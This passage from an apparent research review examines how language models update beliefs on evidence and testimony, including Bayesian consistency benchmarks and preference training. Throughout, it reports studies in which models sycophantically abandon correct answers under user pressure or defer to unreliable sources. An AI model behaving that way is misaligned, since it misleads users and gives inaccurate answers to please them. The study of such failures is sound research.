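Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking of sources in *Talked Out of the Truth*, which tested five models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions about images. A bare statement of the wrong answer changed an average of 58 percent of correct answers. A claim to authority changed 45 percent, an appeal to what others think 40 percent, and an expression of strong conviction 24 percent. These results may not conflict with those of Shapira and colleagues, whose experts were people other than the user. A model might also take a bare statement as information supplied with the question instead of as someone's opinion. This would fit Jhang's finding that adding "Someone said that" usually weakens a claim's effect.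 If so, some of what testers count as giving in to pressure is the model mistaking the user's opinion for part of the question.

### Whether deference to users is a separate habit

Shapira and colleagues tested whether models agree with users to please them. If so, models should agree less when the user can't see the answer. The researchers told the models either that the user would read the answer or that only a private grader would. In both cases, they said that accuracy alone determined the score. The user's wrong suggestion had about the same effect either way. The researchers also used a separate points game to check that the models understood who would see their response.

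This is good evidence that the models don't adjust their answers to the audience named in the prompt, but weaker evidence about where the habit of agreeing came from. A model that learned to agree because raters rewarded agreement might keep doing so even when there is nobody to please.

Shapira and colleagues also compared how often models adopted answers from users and from credible sources. In half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested one was correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 percent of the time and the credible source's 27 percent of the time. The rates for Sonnet 5 were 78 and 98 percent. Opus 5 would rank far above Sonnet 5 on a test that included only user suggestions, but it also rejected most of the credible corrections.

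Opus 5 may have been right to resist changing its answers if it had good reason to be more certain of them. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that differences in certainty could produce the correlation across models. They therefore also changed how individual models behaved, by using system prompts that warned against deferring to users and, for two open models, by adjusting their internal activity.

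These measures made the models defer less to credible sources as well as to users, although the prompts mentioned only users. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones. This means they rose and fell together, but it doesn't show their relative size. If three prompts cut deference to users by 10, 20 and 30 points and deference to credible sources by 1, 2 and 3, the correlation would be perfect even though deference to credible sources fell only a tenth as much.

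An experiment on the two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, gives more direct evidence of a common cause. Shapira and colleagues searched for the weights that contributed most to giving in to users and set 1,000 of them to zero, about one in ten million of each model's weights. The models became less sycophantic, and their scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. But they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources, even though the search had not used such sources. A new search using only credible sources selected about a third of the same weights, while repeating the original search with fresh examples selected 70 to 85 percent of them. The two behaviors therefore appear to depend partly on the same weights.

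### Judging a source by how it sounds

People rarely give an accuracy figure when they cite a source, so a model usually has to estimate one. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* attributes claims to real news sites and compares the models' updates with outside ratings of those sites. The size of an update had a correlation of only 0.03 with a site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

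The problem was partly that the models misjudged the sites and partly that they made little use of their own judgments. When a prompt asked them to rate each site before updating, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the outside ratings. Their updates then correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but only about 0.09 with the outside ones. The prompts may understate how well models use reliability, because a user reports what the site said and might have misquoted it. That possibility is a reason to treat all sites more alike, but it doesn't explain why popularity mattered more than reliability.

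Kim and colleagues gave models passages of differing reliability and found that signs of strong evidence could raise the models' stated confidence without making their answers more accurate. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were less accurate after passages that cited an authority or gave more detail than after anonymous or vague ones. Both confidence and accuracy were higher after recent findings than after older ones, and after controlled experiments than after eyewitness reports.

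Misleading explanations were more damaging in arithmetic. On a set of word problems, GPT-3.5-turbo was right 8 percent of the time with no help, and its confidence averaged 0.74. After it read misleading explanations, its accuracy fell to 2 percent and its confidence rose to 0.93. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell, from 24 to 16.5 percent, but its confidence moved in the right direction, from 0.92 to 0.88.

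In another test on science questions, the passage gave the right answer as a guess or a vague memory. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy rose from 67 to 85 percent, while its confidence stayed about the same. The model evidently used the answer without treating the passage as strong support. The gain in accuracy doesn't show that the model weighed the passage well, because every guess in the test was correct and a model that followed guesses blindly would have gained just as much.

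*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) reports the clearest errors by models. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, read a workplace conversation in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, then gave their own estimates. One source, an analyst, sometimes described a sound method but reported impossible statistics. In one case he estimated customer retention at 75 percent from a sample of 2,400, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03. The normal formula gives an interval about 3.5 points wide, nearly 60 times as wide as his.

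Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence on a scale where 0 means that the model's estimate $\hat{y}$ equals the average of the other sources, $c$, and 1 means that it equals the analyst's figure, $a$:

$$\text{influence}=\frac{\hat{y}-c}{a-c}$$

This test has no reference posterior, but the mistake is clear without one. Impossible statistics should not make the analyst more credible, and should probably make him less credible. Yet adding them increased his influence about 74 percent as much as adding valid statistics did.

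When they reviewed the retention claim by itself, all six models identified the impossible interval at least 95 percent of the time. In the conversation, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned it in only 12 to 29 percent of cases, and even then they often relied on the analyst. In one example, the analyst said 49 percent while the others averaged about 82. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called his interval suspicious but still estimated 52 to 55 percent, which gives him an influence of roughly 0.86.

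Pradhan and Goley also tried a prompt that listed the exact statistical checks to make. With this checklist, two models distinguished impossible statistics from valid ones much better than before, although whoever wrote the prompt had to know in advance which errors to look for. The analyst's influence on GPT-5.4 fell from 0.48 to 0.26 when his statistics were impossible, but only from 0.58 to 0.54 when they were valid. His influence on Opus 4.5 fell from 0.67 to 0.28 with impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 with valid ones. Pradhan and Goley nevertheless conclude that no prompt taught the models to tell the two apart, because each model that trusted the impossible figures less also trusted the valid ones less.

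## Testing updates where no posterior can be calculated

Pradhan and Goley could identify a mistaken response to evidence without calculating a posterior, because impossible statistics should never make an analyst more credible. The right response to ordinary evidence is rarely so clear. Nobody can calculate how far a remark in a negotiation should shift a forecast of its outcome, or how far one detail of a quarrel should shift a judgment about who was at fault. To test a model on such questions, researchers build a reference from the model's own probabilities, check whether its answer changes when they alter something that should not affect it, or check its statements against logical rules that use no probabilities.

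### A reference built from the model's own numbers

Suppose a model is forecasting whether a negotiation will end in a deal, and gives a deal a prior probability of 0.6. The tester then asks how probable it is that the buyer will mention a deadline. The model answers 0.7 if a deal is coming and 0.3 if it isn't. These three numbers commit the model to a posterior:

$$P^*(\text{deal}\mid\text{deadline})=\frac{0.6\times0.7}{0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.3}=\frac{0.42}{0.54}\approx0.78$$

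But when the tester asks directly how probable a deal is once the buyer has mentioned a deadline, the model's answer is 0.9. The model's own likelihood ratio for this evidence is 7/3, which should raise the log-odds by 0.85, but they rose by 1.79, about 2.1 times as much.

The four numbers are inconsistent, but the calculation can't show which is wrong. The answer 0.9 would have been correct if the model had put the chance of a deadline without a deal at 0.12 instead of 0.3. The model may have judged the 0.9 more carefully than the 0.3.

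Atwell and colleagues use this calculation in BASIL on questions that have no agreed answer or leave out information. Models forecast how a conversation will end, judge whether an action is moral, or judge whether it is acceptable in a particular culture. GPT-5.1 wrote the evidence for the first two tasks, and in the third the evidence is the country where the action takes place. The researchers also ask the model how probable the evidence is overall, but they calculate the denominator from its other answers. This avoids absurd results such as probabilities above 1. If the forecasting model had put the overall chance of a deadline at 0.4, for example, dividing 0.42 by that figure would give 1.05.

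Each question comes with no opinion, with a named third party's opinion that the outcome will occur, or with the same opinion from the user ("I believe"). The table shows results when the models stated one probability per question. The error is the root-mean-square gap between the stated and implied posteriors when nobody gives an opinion. The shifts are in log-odds.

| Model | Error | Shift after a third party's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
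|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.31 | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.29 | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

These errors are large. Two independent numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would have a root-mean-square difference of 0.41, so Mistral's stated posteriors were barely related to its other answers. Asking a model how many times out of ten it would call the outcome true produced larger errors, averaging about 0.44 across the six models, compared with 0.30 for a direct question.

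All six models gave extra weight to the user. The smallest model's further shift of 1.16 would raise a probability of 0.6 to 0.83, about as much as a source with a reliability of 0.76 should. Haiku's shift would raise it only to 0.62. The third-party version changes the ranking of the models. Compared with no opinion, the user's opinion moved GPT-4o mini further than Phi-4 (0.40 against 0.29), but most of GPT-4o mini's movement came from hearing anybody's opinion.

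In a smaller test on the 3-billion-parameter Llama, a user who "thinks" the outcome will occur produced a further shift of 0.59, and one who is "pretty sure" produced a further shift of 0.86. The model therefore responded to how certain the speaker sounded as well as to who was speaking.

### Whether the user's opinion makes updating worse

Atwell and colleagues also measured whether the user's opinion moved the model's stated posterior further from the implied one. Across all questions, the effect was small and had no consistent direction, with the error changing by between −0.03 and 0.06. When the user's opinion pushed the answer up, the error grew by 0.03 to 0.21 in cases where the answer was already above the implied posterior, and fell by 0.09 to 0.36 in cases where it was below.

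When an answer is already too high, anything that raises it further must increase the error, so only the size of that increase is a finding. The decrease in error is more informative, because a large shift could have moved the answer past the target. Atwell and colleagues sensibly don't count the decrease as an improvement in reasoning, since the user's opinion happened to compensate for a different mistake.

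Describing the first group as over-updating also assumes that the evidence favours the outcome. If the evidence counts against the outcome, an answer above the implied posterior has moved too little. Atwell and colleagues acknowledge that some of the evidence may not raise the outcome's probability. Two annotators rated 92 percent of the evidence as high quality in a sample of the moral stories, but only 77 percent for the conversations.

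A deeper problem is that the implied posterior reflects the evidence but gives the user's opinion no weight, although Atwell and colleagues regard an opinion as evidence. The method could be used whether or not opinions count as evidence. To include the opinion, a tester could ask the model how probable it is that the user would hold it if the outcome were going to occur, and how probable if it weren't, then multiply the implied odds by the ratio of the first probability to the second.

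### Making the numbers agree

Atwell and colleagues tried to reduce the inconsistency by correcting the models' priors. They fitted the stated priors to the known outcomes, then adjusted both the stated and the implied posteriors to match. Correcting the priors alone increased the average error, but adjusting the posteriors as well reduced it.

This reduction doesn't mean that the models' updates became more consistent. The adjustment multiplies the odds of both posteriors by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same, but the same ratio is a smaller difference in probability when both posteriors are near 0 or 1. Suppose the implied posterior is 0.5, the stated one is 0.73, and the adjustment multiplies the prior odds by nine. The posteriors become 0.90 and 0.96, so the gap falls from 0.23 to 0.06, although the stated odds are still 2.7 times the implied odds.

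They also trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama in two ways. BayesSFT took the 200 answers from each dataset that were closest to the implied posterior and trained the model to give them whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. BayesDPO trained the model to prefer whichever of two candidate answers was closer to the implied posterior. Neither method needs the true answer. Both significantly reduced the gap between stated and implied posteriors, measured with five samples per question.

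The effect on sycophancy is less clear. After BayesSFT, the user's extra influence fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but partly because the model began to follow the third party too, whose influence rose from −0.04 to 0.66. The combined shift after a user's opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78, and with five samples per question it rose from 0.51 to 0.77. BayesDPO reduced the combined shift on both measures, to 0.70 and 0.34. However, a benchmark that asked for one probability per question and scored only the difference between the user and the third party would have ranked BayesSFT higher (0.12 against 0.41).

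### Whether expected and observed updates rise together

BASIL relies on the probabilities models state. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, instead measure the probabilities a model assigns to the words of a hypothesis or a piece of evidence. This lets them test models trained only to continue text, which may not answer questions reliably.

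Take two hypotheses about a speaker, that she is a violinist ($c_1$) or a boxer ($c_2$), and let the evidence $x$ be a sentence about practising with a bow. One can't list every occupation she might have, so the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule is out of reach. Comparing two hypotheses removes it:

$$\Delta_{\text{expected}}=\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)},\qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}}=\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

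The first quantity is how much more likely the model is to produce the sentence about the bow after "violinist" than after "boxer". The second is how much the sentence raises the model's odds of writing "violinist" rather than "boxer". Under Bayes' rule, the two are equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them. Imran and colleagues calculated it over 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and preceding conversation in ten categories.

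The tested models come from five families and have up to about 14 billion parameters. The gradient in the table is the average observed update per unit of expected update. A perfect reasoner would have a gradient of one.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.6 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 |
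| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 15 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 |

The coefficient rose with model size in every family, except that the largest GPT-2 model scored lower than the second largest. Its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906. It also rose with scores on four of six standard benchmarks. Imran and colleagues conclude that larger models update more consistently with Bayes' rule.

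However, the correlation does not measure the size of the updates. A model that always moved a tenth as far as it should, or ten times as far, would still have a coefficient of one. The coefficient shows only whether a model moves further for evidence that it treats as stronger. The gradient shows how far it moves, and every gradient was below one half.

Some of the shortfall in those gradients is probably noise, although they look like the conservatism of Edwards's students. In an ordinary straight-line fit, the gradient equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the observed updates divided by the spread of the expected ones. For the larger Qwen model, the gradient was 0.48 and the correlation 0.74, so the observed updates had about 65 percent of the spread of the expected ones, and random scatter accounts for the rest of the drop, from 0.65 to 0.48. Such scatter is likely because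 the probability of a whole sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning. Imran and colleagues leave the cause open, but they found that gradients were lower for less probable evidence, and the evidence in their tests was much less probable than the hypotheses.

Imran and colleagues contrast their result with that of Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), who found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They suspect that the earlier study's measure, which was based on the size of the error, penalized the more confident model. They may be right, but a model that becomes more confident than its own likelihoods justify is making a mistake, and a correlation can miss it.

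The same coefficient appears in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), where a language model has to infer another player's hidden type from the player's moves. The expected update comes from a model of how each type plays, which makes the test more like one with a known posterior. If an aggressive player raises the stakes 60 percent of the time and a cautious one 20 percent of the time, a raise should add $\ln 3$ to the log-odds of "aggressive". In early rounds, updates to the language models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than updates to their stated beliefs. Updating deteriorated as the games went on, and the updates became smaller. If updates are measured in log-odds, as they are for this coefficient, growing certainty would not justify smaller ones, because a raise should add $\ln 3$ in every round.

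### When a consistent update makes the answer worse

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that replacing an inconsistent model's stated posterior with one calculated from its prior and likelihoods often makes performance worse.

They treat a language model as a rule that takes a prior and some evidence and returns a new belief, and they compare several ways of getting the model to do this. They measure the information processing gap, which Chen and colleagues define as the deviation from a Bayesian update. Filbry and colleagues describe it more specifically as a KL divergence from the product of the model's own prior and likelihoods, over four fixed hypotheses. Some methods had almost no gap. Others appeared to follow a heuristic the model had learned, and these often did better on the task the beliefs were needed for.

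Chen and colleagues attribute this to errors in the models' probabilistic picture of the world. Suppose a symptom is twice as common in people with a disease as in people without it, but the model's stated likelihoods make it ten times as common. Starting from even odds, the correct posterior for someone with the symptom is 0.67, while exact calculation from the model's likelihoods gives 0.91. If the model's answer is 0.70 instead, it has a large information processing gap even though it is much closer to the correct posterior.

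A model with bad likelihoods may still have good posteriors because it has read many more sentences about how likely people with a symptom are to have a disease than about how common the symptom is among healthy people. Multiplying likelihoods can also give a wrong posterior even when each likelihood is right. A fever and a high temperature reading are nearly the same piece of evidence, so multiplying their likelihoods would count it twice, while a direct judgment of the whole case need not. Either explanation would fit the result, but the repair for the first is to get better likelihoods, and the repair for the second is to ask the model about the evidence together.

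### Twenty Questions

Filbry and colleagues tested consistency over a longer run of evidence with Twenty Questions. The model tries to identify one of 40 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. It can ask anything and guess any animal, so nobody can write down the full set of hypotheses. Instead, the program keeps a shortlist, removing and adding animals after each answer. The model rates how compatible each animal on the list is with all the answers so far, and dividing each rating by the sum of the ratings gives the model's posterior.

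The program calculates the reference from the model's own likelihood for each answer. If the model gives "yes" to "Does it swim?" a probability of 0.9 for a duck and 0.3 for a cat, a "yes" triples the odds of a duck relative to a cat. The program starts with equal probabilities for every animal on the shortlist, multiplies in the likelihoods of all the answers in the game, and measures the KL divergence between the result and the model's posterior.

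Without reasoning, all five models diverged far from their own implied posteriors after a few questions. By the end of the game, they gave the right animal at least 30 percentage points less probability than an agent that applied Bayes' rule and chose its questions accordingly. The weaker models almost never identified the animal. Reasoning greatly reduced this divergence in the three models that supported it, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

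The word "compatible" may have caused some of the inconsistency. Suppose each of ten answers has a probability of 0.9 for one animal and 0.8 for another. Multiplying the probabilities makes the first animal $(0.9/0.8)^{10}$, or about 3.2, times as probable as the second. But someone who took compatibility to mean how well an animal fits a typical answer could reasonably rate the animals 0.9 and 0.8, which gives odds of only 1.1 to 1. This discrepancy would grow with every question, even if the model knew the exact probability of each answer for each animal.

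Filbry and colleagues also compared the models' own updates with those of BED-LLM, a system by Choudhury and colleagues (2026) that sets much of the probability model externally, on the assumption that language models judge probabilities badly. Modern reasoning models reached comparable results without BED-LLM. Together with Chen and colleagues' finding, this suggests that forcing a model to obey Bayes' rule helps only if the numbers put into the rule are better than the model's direct judgment.

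### Coherent and wrong

In Twenty Questions, a model can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach the wrong posterior if its likelihoods are wrong. Suppose it gives a whale and an otter even odds and believes that whales are fish. It asks whether the animal is a mammal and hears "yes". It gives that answer a probability of 0.05 if the animal is a whale and 0.95 if it is an otter, so it lowers the whale's probability to 0.05. The divergence between this posterior and the one implied by its own prior and likelihoods is zero. The correct probability is still one half, because both animals are mammals.

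A model that considered every piece of evidence equally probable under every hypothesis would never change its mind, and its BASIL error would also be zero. A model can therefore be highly consistent without learning anything, just as the urn player who always says "one half" can be calibrated without learning anything.

Extreme probabilities also make agreement easy. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) replicates human experiments by Cao and colleagues (2019) with GPT-4o and Claude, and concludes that the models' posteriors match those implied by their own priors and likelihoods fairly well, despite statistically significant deviations. In one of the studies, however, 99.0 percent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6 percent of Claude's were infinite. A likelihood ratio is infinite when the model assigns zero probability to the evidence if the hypothesis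 is false. The implied posterior is then 1 for any nonzero prior, so such cases hardly test whether a model combines a prior with evidence. A model only has to answer "almost certain" to agree, and 75.4 percent of GPT-4o's posteriors and 89.3 percent of Claude's were at least 95 percent.

The "hypocrisy" in the title refers to a separate set of questions, in which the models rated a person who made the same kind of Bayesian inference. Claude gave this person the lowest possible fairness score in every case. Evidently, a model can produce consistent probabilities and still rate people who reason the same way as unfair.

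### Changes that should make no difference

A tester who knows neither the likelihoods nor the posterior may still know that a certain change to a prompt shouldn't affect the correct answer. Samanta and colleagues rely on this in BayesBench's social judgment and medical triage tasks, which vary the speaker's style while keeping the correct verdict the same. The model gets its information from this speaker, who is a persona, so it has to work out both what happened and how the speaker has affected the account.

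This tests resistance to style, but a good reasoner's confidence can rightly change with a patient's style. Suppose stoic patients describe their pain as severe 50 percent of the time when their condition is urgent and 5 percent of the time when it isn't, while dramatic patients do so 95 and 60 percent of the time. If half of each group's cases are urgent, the word "severe" should raise the probability of an urgent condition to 0.91 for a stoic patient but only 0.61 for a dramatic one.

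With a lower prior, even the best verdict can depend on the speaker. If 30 percent of cases are urgent, the same word justifies a 0.81 probability of urgency for the stoic patient and 0.40 for the dramatic one. A model that calls the first case urgent and the second not urgent has reasoned correctly, even though both patients may have the same condition. A change of verdict is clearly a mistake only when the rest of the conversation contains enough information to correct for the speaker's manner.

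Social judgments raise a further problem because the user telling the story usually has a side. Suppose a model judging a quarrel between Ann and Ben supports Ann with a probability of 0.7 when she tells the story and 0.4 when Ben does. Ben then gets 0.6 when he tells it, so the storyteller's average is 0.65, compared with 0.5 for an unbiased judge. Swapping the storyteller measures this pro-user bias without requiring a judgment about who was right, much as swapping answer letters measures a preference for "A".

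The comparison is fair only if both versions contain the same facts. If Ann leaves out her own insult and Ben leaves out his, readers of the two versions have different evidence and should reach different conclusions. A model that discounts for what the storyteller might have omitted would still do better than one that doesn't, but the right discount is unknown.

A model that ignores the evidence can also get a perfect score on tests of this kind. For example, a model that sends every patient to the emergency department will never change its verdict when the speaker's style changes. A triage test therefore also needs changes that should alter the verdict, as the Bayesian-witness benchmark has. One such change is adding a symptom that any doctor would agree makes the case urgent. This tests the direction of the update but not its size.

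### Rules of revision without probabilities

Many beliefs that people express to a model have no numbers attached, so AGM-Bench (2026) uses logical rules of belief revision. AGM stands for Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published their theory in 1985. The theory treats a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences and everything that follows from them, and it sets out conditions, called postulates, that the set should meet after new information arrives.

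One of them, the success postulate, requires the reasoner to accept the new information. Suppose a model believes that the museum opens every Monday and that today is Monday, and therefore that the museum is open today. If it then learns that the museum is closed today, it has to accept this. Another postulate requires the revised set of beliefs to be consistent, so the model must also give up the rule about Mondays or its belief that today is Monday. The postulates don't determine which, because that depends on how firmly the reasoner holds each belief.

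The vacuity postulate covers new information that contradicts none of the model's existing beliefs. The model should add the new belief and keep all the others. For example, a model that believes today is Monday has revised too much if learning that it is raining makes it unsure of the day.

Such rules can catch failures that a probability score would miss. Suppose a model planning a trip is told that the flight has been cancelled. It assigns the correct probability to the cancellation but still recommends a restaurant near the destination for that evening, so it has kept a belief that depended on the flight. A tester using probabilities would have to ask about every consequence separately to find such leftover beliefs.

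However, the success postulate is a poor guide to testimony because it would require a model to believe a null source. The theory assumes that the reasoner has already decided to accept the information, whereas the threshold benchmark tests that decision. Treating "the source asserts B" as the new information, instead of B itself, avoids the conflict, but then the postulates no longer determine whether the model should believe B.

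Vacuity can even conflict with Bayes' rule. Suppose a player in the urn game "believes" any claim to which he gives a probability of at least 0.85. After two red balls, he gives urn A a probability of 0.9, so he believes that the urn is A. He gives red a probability of only 0.7 on the next draw, so he does not believe that the next ball will be red. If the ball is blue, it contradicts nothing he believed, and vacuity requires him to keep believing that the urn is A. But the blue ball lowers the probability of A to 0.75, which is below his threshold, so a player who follows Bayes' rule stops believing it.

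He has made no mistake. The two theories differ because evidence can weaken a belief without contradicting it, and a set of sentences cannot represent that weakening. A benchmark based on these postulates is therefore best suited to information the model is told in the prompt to treat as certain, and poorly suited to noisy cues and witnesses who may be wrong.

### Separating misread evidence from bad updating

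Let $q$ be the posterior that a model states, $q^*$ the one implied by its own prior and likelihoods, and $b$ the reference posterior. On the log-odds scale, the total error has two parts:

$$\operatorname{logit}(q)-\operatorname{logit}(b)=\big[\operatorname{logit}(q)-\operatorname{logit}(q^*)\big]+\big[\operatorname{logit}(q^*)-\operatorname{logit}(b)\big]$$

The first bracket is the model's inconsistency, and the second is its misjudgment of the prior and the evidence. BASIL and Twenty Questions measure only the inconsistency, in probabilities rather than log-odds. A task with a known posterior measures the sum of the two.

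A model's errors in estimating likelihoods and in updating on them can cancel. Suppose the correct likelihood ratio is four, but the model's stated likelihoods give a ratio of two. From even odds, the correct posterior is 0.8 and the one implied by the model's likelihoods is 0.67. If the model answers 0.8, a known-posterior test finds no error, while BASIL would find a gap of 0.13. If it answers 0.67, BASIL finds no error and the known-posterior test finds the gap. The heuristics in Chen and colleagues' experiments seem to have been closer to the first case. The researchers needed the task's independent measure of success to tell that the inconsistent answers were better.

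A test set in a constructed world can show whether an update was the right size, which agreement among a model's own answers cannot. But the prompt usually states how strong the evidence is. Gemma-4-31B, with reasoning on, had almost no error on the simple protein problems however many experiments it saw, whereas it stayed consistent in Twenty Questions for only about ten answers. It could copy the distributions from the prompt in the protein task, but in the game it had to decide for itself how probable it was that a duck swims, and later make a compatible judgment. Only a test that leaves such judgments to the model can show whether it uses its own knowledge consistently, as it needs to in ordinary conversation.

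The two methods would be more useful together. A designer could ask for a model's prior and likelihoods in a world where correct values exist but the model has to estimate them from examples in the prompt. The urn game by Arnold and colleagues is close to this, because most models combined the evidence correctly given the reliability they had chosen, and differed mainly in which reliability they chose. With three extra questions per problem, the designer could calculate both brackets of the formula for every answer, and could also test whether self-consistent models tend to be closer to the truth. Anyone who uses a consistency score on moral or political questions has to assume that they do.

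## Training and altering models to update correctly

In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung argue that rewarding a model for keeping its answer when a user merely insists, and for changing it when a reliable source disagrees, can't teach the model to reject an unreliable source. They show this failure in Qwen2.5-7B, then train models on examples whose labels depend on the source's reliability, with better but uneven results.

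### Training pairs that never label reliability

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. In the usual training against sycophancy, the better response keeps the model's answer when the user makes a bare assertion and changes it when the user gives testimony with reasons. The labels don't depend on how reliable the source is, so the rules "follow testimony" and "follow reliable testimony" fit the training pairs equally well.

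Yang and Yeung trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way several times, giving the update examples more weight each time. They then tested it on bare pressure, a reliable source and a null source. The scores are averages of two runs:

| Weight on update examples | Update | Reject | Update plus reject | Resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
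| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| No training | 0.67 | 0.52 | 1.19 | 0.16 |
| No training, rule stated in the prompt | 0.75 | 0.57 | 1.32 | 0.23 |

Correct updating rises from 0.00 to 0.97, while rejection of the null source falls from 0.85 to 0.00. A model that can't tell the reliable source from the null source changes its answer equally often for both, so its update and reject scores add up to one. The sum is between 0.84 and 1.08 in the trained models and 1.19 in the untrained model, so training made the model worse at telling the sources apart. If all reports were readable, the model trained at a weight of 0.5 changed its answer more often for the null source (70 percent) than for the reliable one (54 percent).

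The argument about labels doesn't prove that this had to happen, and Yang and Yeung don't call it a theorem. The test prompts state the source's reliability, and nothing in the training penalized a model for using that figure. A model with a firmer grasp of the figure might have kept using it. The frontier models that Shapira and colleagues tested had a similar problem, though. Adding a warning to the prompt against deferring to users also made them defer less to credible sources.

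### Preference training on the threshold benchmark

The remedy is to make the labels depend on reliability. Yang and Yeung trained Qwen2.5-7B on their threshold benchmark, where the model should change its answer only if the source's stated reliability $r$ exceeds the prior strength $p$. They mixed in examples of bare pressure and of sources described in words as reliable or unreliable. Their main method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

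$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the better and worse reports, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant, which Yang and Yeung set to 0.3. The loss falls as the better report gains probability relative to the worse one. They also added a term that rewards a high probability for the better report, regardless of the worse report's probability.

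| Qwen2.5-7B | Decision accuracy | Rank correlation of $r$ with changing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| No training, rule stated in the prompt | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Imitation of the correct reports | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| DPO, average of three runs | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| DPO, "change" and "keep" examples from different problems | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| IPO, average of three runs | 0.86 | 0.60 |

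IPO, another preference method with a different loss, scored 0.86, so the gain isn't specific to DPO. The model evidently doesn't have to see both correct actions on the same problem, since training also worked when the "change" and "keep" examples came from different problems. Training the model to imitate the correct reports did worse than no training. Adding worked examples to the untrained model's prompt lowered its accuracy to 0.46.

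DPO also removed the trade-off between updating and rejecting. On wordings from the training set, the three runs scored 1.00 on both. They scored about 0.74 on resisting, so pressure alone still changed roughly one answer in four.

An accuracy of 0.84 isn't enough to show that the model compares $r$ with $p$, since a model that ignores the cues can score 0.83. The switching threshold is better evidence because it rose with the prior strength in all three runs. The average threshold rose from a reliability of 0.75 at $p$ = 0.6 to 0.89 at $p$ = 0.9.

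The strongest evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.60 before training and averaged 0.87 over three runs after training. Two of those runs reached 0.94 and 0.91. No rule based on $r$ alone can score that high on an evenly balanced grid. The third run reached only 0.74, so results vary between runs. The mix of examples also matters, because too many "keep" examples pushed Llama towards never changing its answer.

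The researchers had adjusted their recipe while working with one benchmark, so they repeated the Qwen test on newly generated problems without changing anything. Accuracy was 0.86, which makes it unlikely that they had merely tuned the recipe to the original problems.

### Where the trained models fail

Yang and Yeung describe the trained Qwen model as slightly conservative, with a threshold about 0.1 above the correct one, but the model is too cautious when the earlier evidence is weak and about right when that evidence is strong. On a grid this coarse, a perfect model's estimated threshold would rise from 0.65 at $p$ = 0.6 to about 0.93 at $p$ = 0.9, whereas the trained model's rises from 0.75 to 0.89. This is only half the correct increase, so the model's behaviour falls between the correct rule and a fixed cut-off for trusting a source.

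Because of these errors, the trained model usually keeps its original answer at $p$ = 0.6 when a source with a reliability of 0.7 disagrees, even though the original then has only a 39 percent chance of being right. The fault may lie in how the model interprets the cues rather than in how it treats the source. If it took weak cues to justify a probability of 0.75, it would be right to change its answer only for a source with a reliability above 0.75. Comparing each threshold with the confidence the model stated beforehand would show which is the case.

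Yang and Yeung cite the model's accuracy of 0.66 on reliabilities absent from its training (0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85) as evidence that it reads numbers instead of memorising them. But a model that never changed its answer would score 0.625, since it would be right in 10 of those 16 cells. The model's score of 0.81 on percentages, after training only on decimals, is more convincing evidence that it can read the figure in an unfamiliar form.

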